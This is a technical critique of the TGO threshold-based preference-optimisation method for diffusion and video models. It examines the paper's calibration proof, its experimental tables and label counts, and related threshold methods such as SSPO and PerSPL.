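Suppose one prompt has three equally likely responses with scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another has three with scores of 7, 8 and 9. The median of all six scores is 5, so TGO labels every response to the first prompt as bad and every response to the second as good.

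The exact threshold is always above a prompt's mean reward and below its highest reward, so for any β it lies between 2 and 3 on the first prompt and between 8 and 9 on the second. The optimal policy raises the probability of the responses that score 3 and 9 and lowers the other four. TGO therefore mislabels three of the six responses, those that score 3, 7 and 8, which is as many as random labels would get wrong on average.

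The weight partly makes up for this. At the start of training, the push on each response's log probability is proportional to w, with a plus sign for good labels and a minus sign for bad ones. With c = 5, the pushes are −21, −16 and −11 on the first prompt and +11, +16 and +21 on the second. Subtracting each prompt's average leaves −5, 0 and +5 for both prompts. If the responses come from the current policy, the average drops out of the expected gradient, as any baseline does. The first steps then make the best response to each prompt more likely and the worst less likely, despite the wrong labels. With c = 0, all the responses to a prompt would get the same push, and the expected gradient would be zero.

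This correction weakens as training continues, because the logistic function changes the pushes by different amounts. It also fails if the responses come from other models. The table shows the policies that minimise the loss for β = 1 and c = 5, assuming unlimited training and a network that can represent any distribution:

| Response | Optimal probability, both prompts | TGO, scores 1, 2, 3 | TGO, scores 7, 8, 9 |
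|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 0.090 | 0 | 0.261 |
| Middle score | 0.245 | 0 | 0.337 |
| Highest score | 0.665 | 1 | 0.402 |

The two prompts have the same optimal policy because their scores differ only by a constant of 6. But TGO collapses to one response on the first prompt and stays close to the reference on the second. Real training runs stop long before these endpoints.

Hard labels also discard information about how much each response's probability should change. At β = 1, the exact log ratios for the second prompt are −1.31, −0.31 and +0.69, and a label can record only their signs. For a single response labelled good, the loss keeps falling as the response's probability rises, whether its score is 5.1 or 9. The weight is 1.5 for a score of 5.1 and 21 for a score of 9. The larger weight makes training raise the probability more strongly, but it does not set a point at which the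 increase should stop.

### The calibration claim

Bai and colleagues give three guarantees. Two of them are that, as the dataset grows, the fitted parameters approach the minimiser of TGO's own loss and their average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. These two results do not show how far the fitted parameters are from the KL-regularised optimum, and Bai and colleagues note that the guarantees concern the substitute loss.

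The third guarantee, which they call calibration, does concern the exact rule. It assumes that the score is an increasing function of the reward plus noise ξ. The probability of a wrong label is then supposed to be

O( ε_τ + ‖ξ‖ )

where ε_τ is the sampling error in the percentile, which shrinks like 1/√n, and ‖ξ‖ measures the size of the noise.

The two-prompt example contradicts this bound. It has no noise, and a dataset with a million copies of each score still has a median of exactly 5, so both terms are zero while half of the labels are wrong. The proof assumes that a label can be wrong only if noise or sampling error moves a score across the boundary, which is true only if the true percentile matches V*(x) on every prompt. A correct bound needs another term for the probability that a reward lies between V*(x) and the cut-off, and more data does not reduce this term.

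The term would remain even if every prompt had the same score distribution, because V*(x) depends on β and the median does not. If rewards are normally distributed and β equals their standard deviation, the exact threshold is at the 69th percentile, so using the median mislabels 19 per cent of responses. As with QRPO, the correct percentile rises as β falls, but TGO sets p and β separately.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that a global threshold may be suboptimal when score distributions differ strongly between prompts or groups of prompts, and suggest that "prompt-conditional thresholds could be more appropriate" then. Their calibration result does not include this condition.

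### Experiments on images and video

Most of the experiments used diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. The exact probability of an image is generally impractical to compute for these models, so TGO replaces the log probability with the negative squared error of the model's denoised prediction, divided by a temperature of 0.001.

In the first experiment, reward models scored images generated from 10,000 prompts. Training took 78 steps with 128 images each, about one pass over the prompts. On the image model Stable Diffusion (SD) v1.4, the average score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, rose from 0.141 to 0.352 with TGO and to 0.235 with SFT on the images labelled good. On Meissonic, which fills in masked image tokens, it rose from 0.823 to 0.937 with TGO and to 0.922 with SFT. Both methods used the same cut-off, so the comparison does not test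 the choice of threshold, and TGO's lead comes from its use of the low-scoring images and the weights.

The second experiment used Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset in which people chose between two images for the same prompt. Bai and colleagues turned these choices into a score for each image by counting its wins, and trained SD v1.5. The table shows three of the five automatic scores on the HPSv2 test prompts:

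| Method | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 before training | 20.71 | 0.2455 | 0.1384 |
| SFT | 21.09 | 0.2733 | 0.4744 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.14 | 0.2593 | 0.3672 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.24 | 0.2873 | 0.7365 |
| AlignProp | 20.64 | 0.2412 | 0.1066 |
| DSPO | 20.64 | 0.2412 | 0.1066 |
| TGO | 21.45 | 0.2961 | 0.7595 |

TGO had the highest average on all five scores and all three sets of test prompts, and GPT-5 preferred its images to those of every other method. Its lead over Diffusion-KTO is small, at 0.023 on ImageReward, and the table has no error bars. A separate comparison of percentiles gives 0.7514 for the median on the same prompts, so the result varies by at least 0.008 between the paper's tables.

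The AlignProp and DSPO rows are probably wrong. On HPSv2, the two methods have identical scores, which are slightly worse than the untrained model's. On the other two test sets, all five of their scores are exactly the same as the untrained model's. Bai and colleagues do not explain this, but the evaluation may have loaded untrained weights for both methods. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025), which also tested DSPO on SD 1.5 with HPSv2 prompts, found that it raised ImageReward from −0.047 to 0.648, compared with 0.559 for Diffusion-KTO. The two papers' absolute scores are not comparable, but DSPO clearly changes the model and may be a stronger competitor than Diffusion-KTO. TGO's lead over DSPO and AlignProp is therefore unproven.

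Bai and colleagues say they labelled the Pick-a-Pic training images by splitting them at the median score, but they report 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones, so only 26 per cent are good. Their rule counts a score equal to the median as good, so at least half should be. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, the Diffusion-KTO paper, reports the same two counts, but it labelled an image as desirable if people had preferred it at least once. Bai and colleagues say they adopted Diffusion-KTO's conversion to keep the comparison fair, but they do not explain how it fits with a median split.

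The two descriptions would agree if the median number of wins were 0 and only scores strictly above it counted as good. But then the 10th, 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles would all be 0 and give the same labels, while the reported results differ between them. The percentile test may therefore have used other scores. These are its ImageReward averages:

| Percentile p | Pick-a-Pic prompts | PartiPrompts | HPSv2 prompts |
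|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.491 | 0.570 | 0.672 |
| 0.3 | 0.682 | 0.586 | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 0.673 | 0.649 | 0.751 |
| 0.7 | 0.383 | 0.434 | 0.517 |
| 0.9 | 0.339 | 0.464 | 0.531 |

Percentiles of 0.3 and 0.5 did best overall, while 0.7 and 0.9 lowered several of the scores. The exception was the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt and was highest at 0.9 on two of the test sets. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to too few good examples. This suggests that p mainly balances upward and downward pushes. If it served as an estimate of V*(x), values above the median should often do better, because V*(x) is above the mean reward.

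The tests of c support the earlier point about the weight. Images from the default setting, c = 5, beat those from c = 1 in 59 to 67 per cent of comparisons, depending on the scorer. Bai and colleagues did not test c = 0, which would have shown how well the labels work on their own. A fixed c also has different effects for different scorers. A score 0.04 from the cut-off, a large distance for HPSv2.1, has a weight of only 1.2, while a score 0.5 away, which is common for ImageReward, has a weight of 3.5.

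TGO also improved the video model Wan 1.3B, raising its overall VideoReward score from −2.09 to −1.18. KTO raised it to −1.37 and SFT to −1.69. Most of TGO's lead over KTO came from the motion rating. VideoReward also supplied the training scores, so this test cannot show whether the model learned to exploit VideoReward's errors.

### Use with language models

Bai and colleagues did not test TGO on language models. The loss is easy to apply to them and becomes more exact, because a language model can compute the log probability of a response. The default β = 1 may not suit them, however. If each token's log probability in a 1,000-token response rises by 0.01, the implicit reward is 10. The logistic function is then so flat that labelling the response good has almost no further effect.

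The BCO and DRO experiments on language models give indirect evidence that the cut-off matters. BCO did worse with δ fixed at 0, which makes its loss the same as TGO's unweighted loss, and DRO did worse with one V per batch than with one per prompt. Neither study used TGO's weight, which might narrow these gaps.

### The threshold in SSPO

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, also use one cut-off for all prompts and call it an "optimal threshold". Their method, SSPO, combines a small set of human comparisons with a large pool of unlabelled responses. Its optimal threshold is the value δ that minimises the probability of mistaking a winning response for a losing one or the reverse:

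R(δ) = P(win) P( reward < δ | win ) + P(lose) P( reward > δ | lose )

SSPO's threshold differs from V*(x) because it depends on which responses people compared, whereas V*(x) depends on β and on every response the reference policy could write. In the earlier example, annotators compare only A and B, so any δ between the two rewards minimises the labelling error. SSPO would therefore treat B as a good response, although the exact solution lowers B's probability.

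SSPO also applies its threshold to a different score, β times the average log probability per token under the policy being trained. This score changes as the model learns, so Lee and colleagues repeatedly fit smooth curves to the distributions of winning and losing scores, find the δ with the lowest error and apply a moving average. Each response in the unlabelled pool then counts as a win or loss against an imaginary response with score δ. Training begins with the human comparisons alone and gradually gives more weight to the pool.

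Their theorem states that, if the two distributions are far enough apart, some threshold separates all the winning responses from all the losing ones in the dataset with high probability. The required gap is large, at about 9 standard deviations between the means for 611 comparisons, 95 per cent confidence and equal spreads. Lee and colleagues show that the distributions overlap heavily early in training, and present the theorem as a conceptual foundation.

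The practical results are better than this condition would suggest. Trained on those 611 comparisons (1 per cent of UltraFeedback) and about 20,800 unlabelled responses, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 26.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction. The best other method scored 18.2 per cent with the same comparisons and 19.1 per cent with ten times as many. On Llama-3-8B, SSPO had no advantage with 1 per cent of the comparisons, but with 10 per cent it led by 20.7 to 16.7. The main ablations kept the threshold while varying the training schedule and the assumed share of good responses in the pool. The gain could therefore come partly from imitating good responses in the pool, regardless of where the cut-off lies.

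### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why a global cut-off is risky for scores from a model trained on comparisons. Suppose the model scores two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, but with any cut-off between 1 and 100, the losing response to the first prompt counts as good and the winning response to the second counts as bad. The training loss cannot correct this because it depends only on score differences within a pair.

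PerSPL trains reward models for individual users, with a small penalty on the square of each pair's average score that pulls the averages towards zero. In the example, full centring would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. The method then fits a cut-off for each user and labels only the unlabelled responses whose scores are clearly on one side of it. Xu and colleagues report higher average accuracy than seven other methods on four benchmarks, including 83.0 per cent against 81.3 for the next best on Chatbot Arena, for users seen in training. Each user has one cut-off, and centring makes it relative to each prompt's own responses, but the method still does not estimate V*(x).

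Even similar prompts can need such a correction. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model completed the sentence "Thank you for your …, but" in a polite but firm tone. The prompts differed only in the missing words, such as "bid" or "confidential tip", but their rewards were on different scales. The researchers therefore subtracted each prompt's mean reward and divided by its standard deviation, using 50 completions for each training prompt. In the two-prompt example, this step would turn both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and a single cut-off slightly above 0 would label all six responses correctly.

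TGO could use the same correction wherever a model generates the training data and a reward model scores it, as in the experiment with 10,000 prompts. This would require several outputs per prompt instead of one. QRPO's loss could also use those outputs directly, by ranking each response among the responses to its prompt, which keeps information about the size of the change that TGO's labels discard. For stored datasets with one rating per prompt, each prompt's threshold would have to come from a model that generalises between prompts, such as DRO's value network or the approval estimates in the 2024 version of BCO.
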